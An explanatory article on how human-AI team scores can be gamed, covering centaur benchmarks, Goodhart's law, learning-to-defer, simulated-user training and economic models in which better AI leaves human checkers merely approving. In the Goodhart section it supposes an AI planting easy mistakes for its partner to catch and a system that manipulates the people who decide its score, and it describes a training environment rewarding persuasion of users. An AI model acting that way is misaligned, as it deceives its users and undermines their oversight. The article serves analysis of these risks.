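# How AI systems can game human-AI team scores

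## What is a human-AI team score, and what would it mean to game one?

A human-AI team score measures how well a person and an AI system do a task together. Most AI benchmarks score only the answers a model gives on its own. Some economists and computer scientists now want developers to aim for better team results instead, hoping this will produce systems that make people better at their work. But developers can raise almost any score without improving what they care about, and a team score has an extra weakness because the person may stop checking the AI's answers or accept a wrong one that sounds right.

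Suppose a person working alone gets 60 questions right on a 100-question test, an AI system alone gets 90, and the two together get 90. The team's score contains almost no information about the person. They may have approved every AI answer without reading any, or they may have worked through the whole test, corrected six of the AI's ten mistakes, and overruled six of its right answers.

T is the team's score, H is what the person scores without AI, and A is what the AI scores without a person. Uplift is T minus H, the person's gain from having the AI, and here it is 30 points. Synergy is T minus the larger of H and A, so it is positive only if the team beats both members working alone. Here it is zero, so the person could have gained all 30 points by copying the AI.

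The maximum possible synergy depends on how many of the ten questions the AI missed the person can answer correctly. If the person's right answers fall independently of the AI's, the person would know about six of the ten, and a team that always went with whichever member was right would score 96. If the person knew all ten, that team would score 100.

The word "centaur" for a human-machine team comes from chess, where "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 let people play with computer help. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) recounts that these pairs outperformed the best humans and the best machines of the day, and that players reported finding relative advantages over their program even though it was stronger than any human.

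*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 experienced coders on programming tasks with and without AI help, and tested five language models alone on tasks of the same kind. People alone passed 18.89% of the time, models alone 0.67%, and people with AI 31.11%. Since H is larger than A, uplift and synergy are both 12.22 points. The gain is real, but A is tiny partly because of how the tasks were selected. *CentaurEval* included a task template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of 20 sample tasks built from it, and each of several leading models solved at most 10% of a further ten. Vague requirements, diagrams and badly documented old code made the tasks hard for the models. A newer model that handled these well would raise A and could eliminate the synergy without any change in the people.

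### The case for scoring the team

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson supplied much of the motivation before anyone proposed a benchmark. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) distinguishes automation, where a machine does what a person already does, from augmentation, where it lets a person do something new. Workers lose bargaining power when a machine can replace them, but they can insist on a share of the gains if they remain indispensable. He thinks researchers, managers and governments all lean too far toward automation. Researchers do so because an existing human skill is a convenient thing to copy, since people have already shown that it can be done.

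Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) responded to this worry in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, by proposing that the field make more use of "centaur evaluations", in which humans and AI solve tasks jointly. In the simplest version, as they explain it to lay readers, many people do a writing or coding task with different AI models, and the evaluator compares the outcomes.

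The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, lists three required parts of such a test. The first is who takes part and what training they get. The organisers might recruit from a pool of online workers, let each developer bring its own people, or use simulated humans. The second is the interface, which determines what the person and the model can see and do and how they submit an answer. The third is the scoring rule, including any limit on time or computing. Transcripts of the sessions are optional.

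The scheme then borrows a production function from economics. Let K be the budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) or of computing, and let L be minutes of human time. K plays the part of capital and L of labour. For model *i*, the team's performance is

Y = fᵢ(K, L).

Setting either input to zero gives a baseline. In the notation above, f(0, L) is H, f(K, 0) is A, and f(K, L) is T. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab encourages evaluators to report all three, along with how much the AI adds to the person's score and how much the person adds to the AI's. In the 60-90-90 case, the AI adds 30 points and the person adds none, which a reader couldn't tell from T alone.

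Evaluators should also report marginal values, meaning the change in performance per extra minute of human time, ∂f/∂L, and per extra token, ∂f/∂K. These give more detail than the baselines. For example, the person's minutes may add zero on average, yet the first ten could lower the score, while the person is still overruling good answers, and the next twenty could raise it back. A ranking of models therefore holds only at a chosen K and L. An assistant that does best with users who have two minutes may do badly with users who have an hour. The function also has no term for what the person can do next month without the AI.

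Proponents of team benchmarks argue that they would steer developers toward augmentation because laboratories improve what they measure. A team benchmark rewards habits such as asking a good clarifying question or laying out an answer so that a reader can check it when they help the person, while a solo benchmark gives no credit for them. In *Position*, another conference paper with the same general aim, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) add that current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers. They also cite earlier work by Bansal and colleagues in which raising an AI's solo accuracy could make the team less useful, because people found the more complex model harder to predict.

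Some evidence suggests that the choice of target changes which model wins. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had models do seven work tasks themselves and also write advice for a weaker model, which then did the same tasks. The models' rankings at doing the work and at advising were only modestly correlated, and on five of the seven tasks, the model that did the work best was not the best adviser. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with any model's advice. So a lab that picks its best solo performer may well be passing over a better assistant. However, a language model stood in for the person, and language models also judged the work, so the experiment leaves out most of what makes people hard to help.

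Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, question whether using human performance as the benchmark for AI leads to the losses in jobs and equality that Brynjolfsson fears. If they are right, the case for team scores is somewhat less urgent, though a buyer who wants a good assistant would still want to know which model assists well. The idea has kept spreading. According to *Beyond the Turing test* (2026), a notice from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, an August 2026 article in *Science* called for evaluators to look at partnership instead of whether a system can match or replace a human.

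However, the steering argument has a flaw. T rises if the AI becomes a better partner, but it also rises if the AI gets more answers right and the person approves them. A developer who raises A from 90 to 95 can raise T to 95 without making the AI a better partner. Comparing T with the baselines would reveal this, but only if someone uses the baselines to rank models.

### What the score should stand for

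Whether that developer has done anything wrong depends on what the score was for. Kulveit and colleagues propose a long list of metrics for human-AI teams, including the accuracy and usefulness of results, gains in learning and understanding, appropriate reliance on the AI, and the person's sense of control. Four aims cover most of what people seem to want from a team score, and they soon diverge.

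The simplest aim is good output. Someone who needs a correct translation of a letter has no reason to mind that the AI did all of it. They can take a team score of 90 at face value, and approving everything in thirty seconds saves them an afternoon of work.

A hospital that puts a doctor beside a diagnostic system usually wants the doctor to catch the system's errors. If the doctor approves all ten mistakes the AI makes in the example, the hospital is paying for a safeguard it doesn't get, and T is still 90.

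A team score T from a single session also doesn't measure whether people become more skilled. A law firm, for example, may want its trainees to be better lawyers after a year with an AI than before it. To check this, the firm would have to measure H, the trainees' score without the AI, again later.

The hardest aim to measure is human control over the result, meaning that the person's judgement decides what happens. This can matter even if the person is no more accurate than the machine, as when a caseworker rules on a family's benefits and the family expects a person to have weighed the case. A questionnaire about the sense of control is a weak substitute, because a well-designed screen full of sliders could make people feel in charge of a decision they had no effect on.

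Anyone who calls a team score "gamed" has to say which aim it has failed, because the same session, with the same T of 90, may be a success for the translator's client and a failure for the hospital.

### Goodhart's law, applied to a team

This kind of failure is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote a later and better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. In their proof, which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning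 how often very large gaps occur, and the law is more likely to hold when the tail is long.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures into four types by mechanism. In its set-up, someone has a true goal G but can see only a measure M, and keeps whatever scores above a threshold on M.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. If M equals G plus random error, then whatever has the highest M probably has both a high G and a favorable error. Suppose a company tries twenty assistants, each with a few dozen people, and buys the one with the best T. The winner probably had an able group of people. If the true differences between assistants and the errors are both normally distributed with the same spread, then on average only half of the winner's lead over the mean is real. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable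 for any inexact measure. It is also the mildest kind of Goodhart effect, since the best-scoring assistant is still better on average than one picked at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to choosing basketball players by height alone.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the pressure pushes a system outside the range where the link between measure and goal was observed. Suppose that when the assistant's A is between 60 and 80, members of the teams with the highest T also catch the most errors. With an assistant whose A is 99, errors are so rare that people stop looking for them, so T is higher than ever but almost nobody catches the errors that remain. This variant is harder to foresee than noise because the data from the ordinary range can be perfectly good.

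*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the measure without affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative. The same could happen with a team score if the rules let each developer bring its own human partners. A developer could drill its partners for weeks on the test's format, which would raise T without making the AI a better partner to an ordinary user.

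*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Similarly, if a team score rewards caught errors, an AI could plant easy mistakes for its partner to find. The second party may be the developer, who wants the top place on a leaderboard, or the AI system itself, if training has produced one that manipulates the people who decide its score. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* excluded this last case because the models in its experiments were too weak to do this, but warned that later models might be capable of it.

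These mechanisms often occur together, and it is harder to say how far a developer can raise T before any of them takes effect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because developers can't write their intentions fully into a formula and training never satisfies the formula exactly, so a gap of unknown shape always remains. The paper also argues for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI, a much larger claim that depends on further assumptions about how capable systems behave. The narrower point applies well enough to team scores. Even if T has tracked human error catching so far, it may stop doing so as it rises another ten points.

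### Training, choosing and tuning

How hard a score gets pushed depends on what people do with it, and there are three common uses.

A developer can train a model on the team score, T, by running many sessions with real or simulated people and adjusting the model toward whatever behaviour raised the score. This creates the strongest pressure to game the score, because training can find a trick that nobody at the company had thought of. If agreeable phrasing makes people overrule the AI less often, and that raises T, training will reinforce the phrasing.

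Choosing between finished models by their score creates less pressure toward gaming than training on the score does. A lab might release the highest-scoring of a dozen versions, or a hospital might buy the top-ranked system. The choice doesn't change any model, so it can't produce behavior more extreme than the candidates already show. The main danger is that the winner scored highest by chance. But if a lab builds each new generation from the last winner, repeated selection begins to work like slow training.

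The third use is tuning a product. The developer keeps the model the same but changes what surrounds it, such as the default button, or whether the person must write down an answer before seeing the AI's. Companies routinely do this with A/B tests, in which they show two versions to different groups of live users and keep the better one. If the person in the 100-question example corrects three of the AI's mistakes but overrules five of its right answers, the team scores 88. If a designer then makes disagreeing slightly more tedious, so that the person stops doing it, the score returns to 90. This raises T, but the person no longer corrects the three mistakes.

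### Where the evidence comes from

Very few developers can have gamed a real team score yet, because few such scores exist. Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes its centaur evaluations as "currently being prepared". It says such evaluations are scarce because human studies are expensive and slow, their results are harder to reproduce, and many machine-learning teams have little experience of designing experiments. Simulated humans would be cheaper, but no widely trusted simulator exists. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a first benchmark built on real software issues, and warn that before developers optimise against a signal taken from session logs, they need to know that it measures what they claim it does. Luo and colleagues did run their coding benchmark with 45 people, which is enough to show a gain from working together but far too few to show what years of competition over the score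 would do.

Much of the evidence on gaming therefore comes from related measures that developers have already worked hard to improve, above all human approval. The best-known public example is the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by how people vote when comparing them. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, a chapter of its 2026 AI Index, four companies were within 25 rating points of each other as of March 2026, so a slight gain in how much voters like a model's answers could change the order at the top.

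A vote differs from a team score because the voter doesn't have to finish a task with the model's help. How well lessons about gaming votes apply to team scores depends on who judges the result. If the person in the team is also the judge, a system that has learned to please voters has learned most of what it needs to game the team score, T. With hidden tests, as in the coding study, pleasing the person doesn't raise T by itself, so a system can game T only by changing what the person hands in.

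## How is a team score built into the training or selection of an AI system?

Training a system on T usually takes more scored attempts than real people can take part in, so developers use a stand-in for the person in the training objective. The stand-in may be a formula for when people accept advice, a record of past expert decisions, a program that imitates human players, or a language model that plays the user. Each relies on assumptions about people, and a system can score well by fitting those assumptions even where real people behave differently. In most of these methods, the person's work affects the score only through its effect on the final result.

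### A formula for when people accept advice

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) studies a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories, such as borrowers who will or won't repay) used to advise a person. The classifier outputs a recommended answer and a confidence level. The person then either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. If the person solves the case alone, λ points are also deducted for time and effort. Accepting the answer carries no such deduction.

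The formula assumes that the person solves every case with the same chance *a* of being right, and that they take the classifier's confidence at face value. If the confidence is *p*, accepting is worth p − (1 − p)β on average, and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. A rational person accepts when accepting is worth at least as much, which rearranges to

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

In the main experiments *a* is 1, β is 1 and λ is 0.5, so the person never makes a mistake alone and accepts anything at 75% confidence or above. The expected team utility of a case, ψ, is then

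ψ = (1 + β)·h(y) − β, if the person accepts;
ψ = (1 + β)·a − β − λ, if the person solves,

where h(y) is the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. Nothing about the classifier appears in the second line, which comes to 0.5 with the settings above. Accuracy on cases that the person will solve anyway is therefore worth nothing to the team, and a classifier can afford to lose some of it if that lifts other cases over the threshold.

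Suppose one classifier is certain and right on 50 of 100 cases and 70% confident on the rest, so it gets about 85 right. The person accepts its answers on the first 50 and solves the other 50. Each accepted answer adds 1 to the team's utility, and each case the person solves adds 0.5 because the objective subtracts their effort, so the total is 50 + 25 = 75. A second classifier is certain and right on 60 cases but can only guess at the other 40, so it gets about 80 right, and the team's utility is 60 + 20 = 80. The second classifier is less accurate but gives the higher team utility, even though both teams decide all 100 cases correctly. The gain comes entirely from the person solving ten fewer cases, so training on this objective favours a classifier that reduces the person's work.

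Bansal and colleagues compared classifiers trained for accuracy with classifiers retrained on ψ. They used two types of model on two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered credit, reoffending and hospital deaths. Expected utility rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, usually with some loss of accuracy. But realised utility, which counts the points the team earns from its right and wrong decisions, fell in nine of the twelve, including all eight on real data. On the hospital data, for example, the simpler model's expected utility rose by 0.066 while its realised utility fell from 0.800 to 0.765.

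The two measures can diverge because ψ depends on stated probabilities. A classifier that moves from 80% to 99% confidence in a right answer raises ψ, even though the person would have accepted the answer at 80%. The gap persisted when the researchers searched exhaustively for the best simple classifier on cut-down versions of the data, so poor optimisation doesn't explain it. This is a small Goodhart failure that occurred without a real person taking part.

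On one credit dataset, retraining left the simpler classifier unsure about every case, so the person had to solve all of them, which is the opposite of overreliance. The classifier's accuracy dropped from 73% to 48%, while the team score ψ rose from 0.487 to the 0.5 that the person would have earned alone.

Under the formula, less accurate people also accept more of the AI's recommendations. If *a* falls to 0.8, the threshold drops to 55% confidence. This is sensible if the AI's stated confidence is accurate, but a person who can't solve the case reliably may also struggle to notice when it isn't. Bansal and colleagues ran no tests with people and warn that trusting every confident recommendation can be dangerous in practice.

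### Choosing which cases the person gets

In "learning to defer", the AI decides who answers. It either settles a case itself or passes it to a person, as when a content filter removes obvious spam and leaves the rest to moderators. Older methods charged the model a fixed penalty for each case it passed on, no matter who picked it up. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the person's own loss:

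L = Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ)·ℓ(yᵢ, model's answer) + sᵢ·ℓ(yᵢ, person's answer)].

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model passes case *i* to the human and 0 if it answers, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a bad answer. The change matters when the model and the human are weak on the same kinds of cases. In the paper's example, a model is poor at spotting melanomas that lack pigment, so with a fixed penalty it would pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the team does better when the model answers despite its low confidence.

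Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the version that simply counts errors. Each case costs 1 if whoever decides it is wrong, so the average loss is the team's error rate and minimising it maximises T. The best possible rule is to pass a case *x* to the person when

max P(y | x) ≤ P(m = y | x).

The left side is the model's chance of being right with its best answer, and the right side is the chance that the person's answer, *m*, is right. Since minimising the error count directly is computationally hard, they train on a substitute that treats "defer" as one more label the network can choose:

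loss = −log q(y) − [m = y]·log q(defer).

The network puts probability q on each label, and the bracket equals 1 if the person's recorded answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. When the person was wrong, only the first term remains and the network learns the right label in the usual way. When the person was right, the loss also rewards deferring to them. A developer can add a weight that makes the network's own errors count less on cases the person gets right. A small network that can't learn everything can then specialise in the cases the person tends to get wrong.

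A record of the person's past answers describes them in more detail than a single accuracy figure does, because they can be strong on some cases and weak on others. But the training objective represents the person only by those recorded answers. Madras and colleagues call the decision-maker a "fixed, unknown black-box", and they used a simulated one because real decision data was hard to get. Seven years later, *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) still defined the expert as "a fixed predictor", with an optional penalty for consulting it. The person's right answers count on the cases they receive. They can't catch an error in a case the AI keeps, because they never see it. If the AI is more likely than the person to be right on every case, the person receives none.

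Several 2026 papers relax the assumption that the expert stays the same. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) proposes that deferral itself can make people worse at the task. For example, an airport screener might receive only scans of pointed objects that look suspicious but prove harmless, and after enough of these may wave through a similar object that is dangerous. If so, the screener's old answers overstate how well they will do once the system is running. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) considers experts who change over time. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a language model passes queries to experts with limited capacity, so whether deferring is worthwhile depends on how busy they are. The system gets feedback only on the queries it sent them, and only after they have worked through the queue.

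### A partner copied from human play

Deferral splits a task into separate cases, so it doesn't work when both members act at once. Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn the same reward for each soup they deliver. Developers often train a game-playing agent by having it play with copies of itself. In a cooperative game, such an agent learns to rely on habits that its copy has but a person doesn't.

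Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained a new agent with that model as its partner. When paired with real people, the new agent generally did better than agents trained with copies of themselves. So training with a model of human partners can improve real teamwork, at least in a small game.

The person's moves affect the reward only by changing how many soups the team delivers. An agent that learns to work around a clumsy partner gets the same reward as one that shares out the jobs, if both teams deliver the same number of soups. Later work in chess also found that fitting the agent to the person helped. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI*, report that players did better with AI partners adjusted to their skill level than with stronger partners that weren't.

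### Language models trained on whole conversations

The usual way to train a chat model rewards one reply at a time. This discourages clarifying questions, because a question on its own solves nothing. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead scored a reply by what happened after it. For each candidate reply they had a language model play the user, ran the conversation forward up to two more turns, did this three times, and averaged the scores. The score of a conversation *t* is

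R(t) = S(final answer, reference) − min[λ·tokens, 1] + J(t).

S is task success, measured by similarity to a target article for writing tasks, tests passed for code, and correctness for mathematics. The middle term is a penalty, capped at 1, for the text the user has to read and write. J is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the assistant was. Training then made the model more likely to give the replies with the highest average scores.

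The user's contribution can raise S, but S doesn't show who supplied what. The token penalty counts the user's reading and writing against the score, much as λ does in the formula for accepting advice. J does reward interaction, but it is based on the assistant's behaviour. Under the judge's instructions, an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" gets a top mark, whether or not the user had anything to add.

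The assistant benefits from asking the simulated user questions. The simulated user is instructed to open with vague requests and "minimize effort", but it also has the finished target document and is told to supply details when the assistant asks. It can therefore answer almost any question about what it wants, whereas a real writer often doesn't know yet. The instructions also allow for a user who knows little about the task and might not notice incorrect statements. The reference answer in S would still expose some of these errors.

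The results fit these incentives. On the writing task, the variant that did best on interactivity scored 92, double the base model's 46, but similarity to the target article rose only from 32.2 to 36.8. Wu and colleagues also took a version trained on coding and tested it on unfamiliar questions, some ambiguous and some clear. The training had taught the model to ask more questions, but only partly when to ask them. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the base model, but it also failed to give a direct answer to 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

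In a study with real people, 201 online workers wrote documents with one of three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the base model. However, the participants rated the documents themselves, and the study can't show uplift because it didn't measure H, since nobody wrote without an AI.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight practice environments and trained models on five of them. The model earns a reward *r* on each turn that makes progress. In the travel-booking environment, a question that draws out one of the user's preferences earns 0.2, a correct booking option 0.8, and the best option 1.0. The version of the training that worked best scored a whole conversation as

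R = Σⱼ γʲ⁻¹·rⱼ, with γ = 0.8,

so a point earned on the fifth turn is worth 0.41 of a point earned on the first. The training algorithm compared eight attempts at the same task and reinforced the better ones, giving every turn in an attempt the same credit.

The travel rewards come closer than most to valuing what the person brings, since they credit the model for finding out what the user wants. Another of the five environments rewards persuasion instead. The simulated user starts out strongly agreeing with a controversial statement, and the model earns one sixth of a point for each step it moves the user toward strong disagreement on a seven-level scale. Moving the user back toward agreement earns nothing, and the reward doesn't measure whether the user ended up better informed. Conversations with the simulated users could also run to 16 turns with no per-turn penalty, although the discount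 made late successes worth less.

When Qian and colleagues replaced the simulated users with people in two of the environments, the scores rose. In a game where the model has to guess what the user is thinking of, the smaller model's success rate went from 61% to 78%. The simulated user had mostly replied "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as cooperative and volunteered hints. Part of the gain therefore came from the people's hints, which the score doesn't separate from the model's skill.

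Simulated users are often too helpful. Balog and Zhai describe a "superuser" effect, in which a language model playing a user knows more than ordinary people and answers too perfectly. They add that such models lack the data to imitate how human patience and satisfaction change. An assistant can thus learn habits that work well on a simulated user who never gets bored, and the training score won't show the problem.

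### Has anyone trained on real teams?

In CollabLLM and UserRL, real people took part only after training. Wu and colleagues, who developed CollabLLM, say that sampling many possible conversations with human participants would be costly and impractical. For UserRL, Qian and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to keep by its results on held-back practice tasks, so people played no part in the selection either.

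*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to select models for teamwork, but again without human teammates. It tests 18 models in small teams where one member causes trouble, for example by pressing for an unsafe shortcut or by withdrawing after an upset. The troublemaker follows a script, and the other teammates are language models. The benchmark scores each model only on tasks it can solve alone, so that a failure reflects its teamwork. The best score was 82.2 out of 100, and models of nearly equal general ability differed by up to 11 points. As with *CentaurBench*, a lab that chose by this score might pick a different model than it would by general ability, but it still wouldn't know how well that model works with people.

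It is unclear whether any other 2025 or 2026 model was trained or selected on scores from real human-AI teams. Companies train on ratings from real users, but these, like Arena votes, aren't team scores. A company with a popular coding or writing assistant would have the session logs to try using team scores, and it could do so without publishing anything.

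## Why can a higher team score leave the human with nothing to do but approve?

Most methods for training an AI on a team score assume the person's behavior is fixed. But people decide how carefully to check, and checking carefully rarely finds an error when the AI is nearly always right. In a small economic model, a better AI can keep raising T while the person does less and less, until T almost equals A.

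### How much checking is worth to the person

Suppose the AI errs with probability p. The person looks over each answer with effort e, somewhere between 0 and 1, at a cost c(e) in time and attention. If the answer is wrong, they catch and correct it with probability q(e). The team fails only when the AI errs and the person misses it, so

T = 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses this set-up to study how to pay people who check AI output. The set-up assumes that a checker never turns a right answer into a wrong one, so T can't fall below A. This assumption is generous, since real checkers do sometimes overrule right answers.

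Take the simplest forms for the two functions, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and let the person earn a reward R for every correct answer the team hands in. Their average gain per case is R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2. A little more effort adds to the expected reward at the rate Rp and to the cost at the rate e, so the person stops where the two are equal:

e = Rp.

Effort is therefore proportional to the AI's error rate (up to the maximum of 1), and the team score becomes T = 1 − p + Rp².

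| AI's error rate p | Effort when R = 1 | Errors caught in 10,000 cases | A | T | R needed for effort of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 400 of 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.9901 | 50 |

Between the first row and the last, the team score rises by 15 points, while the amount the person adds shrinks from four points to a hundredth of a point. Part of the drop is harmless, because a better AI leaves fewer errors to catch. But the person also catches a smaller share of the errors that remain, 1% instead of 20%. If a hospital relied on a doctor to catch the AI's rare mistakes, a doctor with that 1% catch rate would miss 99 out of 100.

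Effort never reaches zero in this version because the first moment of attention takes almost no work. Real checking often takes some work just to begin, such as finding the document that the AI summarised. If the cost of effort is 0.05e + e²/2 instead, a person earning R = 1 chooses effort of p − 0.05, so if their AI errs on 5% of cases or fewer, they don't check at all and T equals A exactly.

There is some experimental evidence that people put in less effort when they see a confident AI prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found this in an online fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. The participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so they weren't simply deferring to it.

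### The price of keeping someone alert

An employer who wants more checking could pay more for right answers. Since e = Rp, keeping effort at 0.5 requires a reward of 0.5/p, which is 2.5 when the AI errs on 20% of cases and 50 when it errs on 1%. Most of this money pays for answers the AI got right on its own. At p = 0.01, a person who approves everything unread collects 49.5 per case on average, and one who works at effort 0.5 collects 49.75, only 0.25 more.

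Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument that a rational firm may respond by delaying the AI, using it without a checker and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a related "free-riding effect" in investment work. A better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, so the firm must pay more to prevent shirking.

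Yin and colleagues prove two theorems about how general the problem is. The first covers linear pay, such as a fixed sum for each right answer, or for each right answer in a random sample that the employer marks. To keep effort above any chosen minimum, expected pay per case must be at least

C/p,

where C is a constant that depends on the minimum effort. The reasoning is the same as in the example. Extra effort raises the chance of a right answer only at the rate p·q′(e), so the pay for a right answer must be at least c′(e) divided by that amount, and it grows without limit as p shrinks.

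Their second theorem covers any payment based on which answers were right, including bonuses for high overall accuracy and rewards for agreeing with other workers, provided that another right answer never lowers the pay. For a person who values every extra dollar equally, expected pay must be at least

C·log(1/p).

The quantity log(1/p) grows far more slowly than 1/p. When p falls from 0.2 to 0.01, 1/p becomes twenty times as large, while log(1/p) doesn't quite triple. But log(1/p) still has no upper limit, so pay must grow without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

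The proof of the second theorem assumes that a single pay rule must keep the person working whatever p turns out to be. The slope of expected pay as a function of the team's accuracy, x, must therefore be at least C/(1 − x) at every level of accuracy. Adding up those slopes gives the logarithm. An employer who rewrites the rule each time the AI improves can do better.

For example, suppose p is 0.01 and the employer pays a bonus of about 82 if all the answers in a batch of 100 are right, and nothing otherwise. One missed error then costs the person the whole bonus. In the model above, a person who doesn't mind risk again chooses effort of 0.5, but expected pay is only about 0.5 per case, compared with almost 50 under the linear rule. This scheme has considerable drawbacks, though. The person goes unpaid for roughly two batches in five, and the batch has to grow tenfold if the error rate falls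 tenfold. The employer must also check whether every answer in the batch was right, and an employer who could do that cheaply would have little need for a checker.

Yin and colleagues instead recommend planting known mistakes among the AI's answers so that the reward for checking no longer depends on p.

### What the developer gains by making answers easier to check

The developer could also help by making the AI's output easier to check. For example, a financial assistant could link every figure to its source page instead of just producing a finished table. Yin and colleagues don't give the developer this option, so the calculation below is an original illustration, not a published result.

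Let q(e) = ke, where k measures how easy the output is to check. Keep the cost at e²/2 and the reward at R = 1. The person now chooses effort of kp and catches an error with probability k²p, which gives

T = 1 − p + k²p².

When p = 0.1 and k = 1, T is 0.91. Cutting p by 0.01 raises T by 0.0081, while raising k by 0.01 raises it by 0.0002. T rises at a rate of 1 − 2k²p = 0.8 as p falls and 2kp² = 0.02 as k rises, so for very small changes, cutting p raises T forty times as much as raising k by the same amount.

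The figure of forty assumes that equal steps in p and k take equal work, which is questionable. A step of 0.01 removes a tenth of the AI's errors but makes the output only 1% easier to check. If the developer can change either quantity by 1% for the same money, improving accuracy is worth four times as much as making the output easier to check. Under either comparison, the advantage of improving accuracy grows as the AI becomes more accurate. At p = 0.01, a 1% change in p is worth 49 times as much as a 1% change in k.

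The illustration also assumes that the person knows p, cares only about the reward and the effort, and can't tell a doubtful answer from a safe one, and that the developer cares only about T. Under these conditions, the developer puts the next month's work into accuracy. The person then checks less because errors are rarer, so the developer has even less reason to make checking easier and works on accuracy again. The result is a rubber-stamp equilibrium, in which the person gains nothing by checking more and the developer gains too little from making checking easier to justify the work. T has gone up at every step without anyone cheating, but the person's checking now gives little protection to a buyer who is paying for a safeguard.

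### Can a less accurate AI make a better team?

With k = 1, the team score T = 1 − p + p² is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.75. An AI that errs on 70% of cases gives a team score of 0.79 because the person checks so much harder, so reducing its errors from 70% to 50% lowers the team score. Below 50%, every further reduction in errors raises T. Most AI systems that anyone would use for a task are in that range, so a developer pursuing T has no reason to stop reducing errors.

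An employer can also do without the AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider an employer who must pick a project without knowing which ones are good. A person who makes an effort can discover the payoffs with probability e, and an AI discovers them with probability E at no extra cost. If the AI has the final say, what the person discovers matters only when the AI has discovered nothing. The person therefore works less as the AI gets better and may "fall asleep at the wheel". A later experiment with recruiters examined this prediction.

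When the cost of effort is e²/2, the employer's payoff, as a share of the best possible, is

E + α(1 − E)²,

where α is the share of the value that the employer gets when the person picks their own favourite project. If their interests coincide, α is 1, and writing p for 1 − E turns this into 1 − p + p², the same formula as before. In that case, no imperfect AI serves the employer as well as having no AI at all, because a person with no AI to fall back on puts in full effort. If α is 0.8, the AI must succeed more than 75% of the time before it is worth having. These payoffs count only what the employer receives, however, and ignore the effort that the AI saves the person, which may be the main reason to have it.

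Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may sensibly choose an AI that is less reliable than the best available. If the person has the final say, the employer may even choose a biased AI whose fallback choice the person dislikes enough to put in effort to avoid it. Athey and colleagues call this "antagonistic AI". But an employer would always choose a perfect AI if one were available, and has no reason to choose a worse AI if people's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality.

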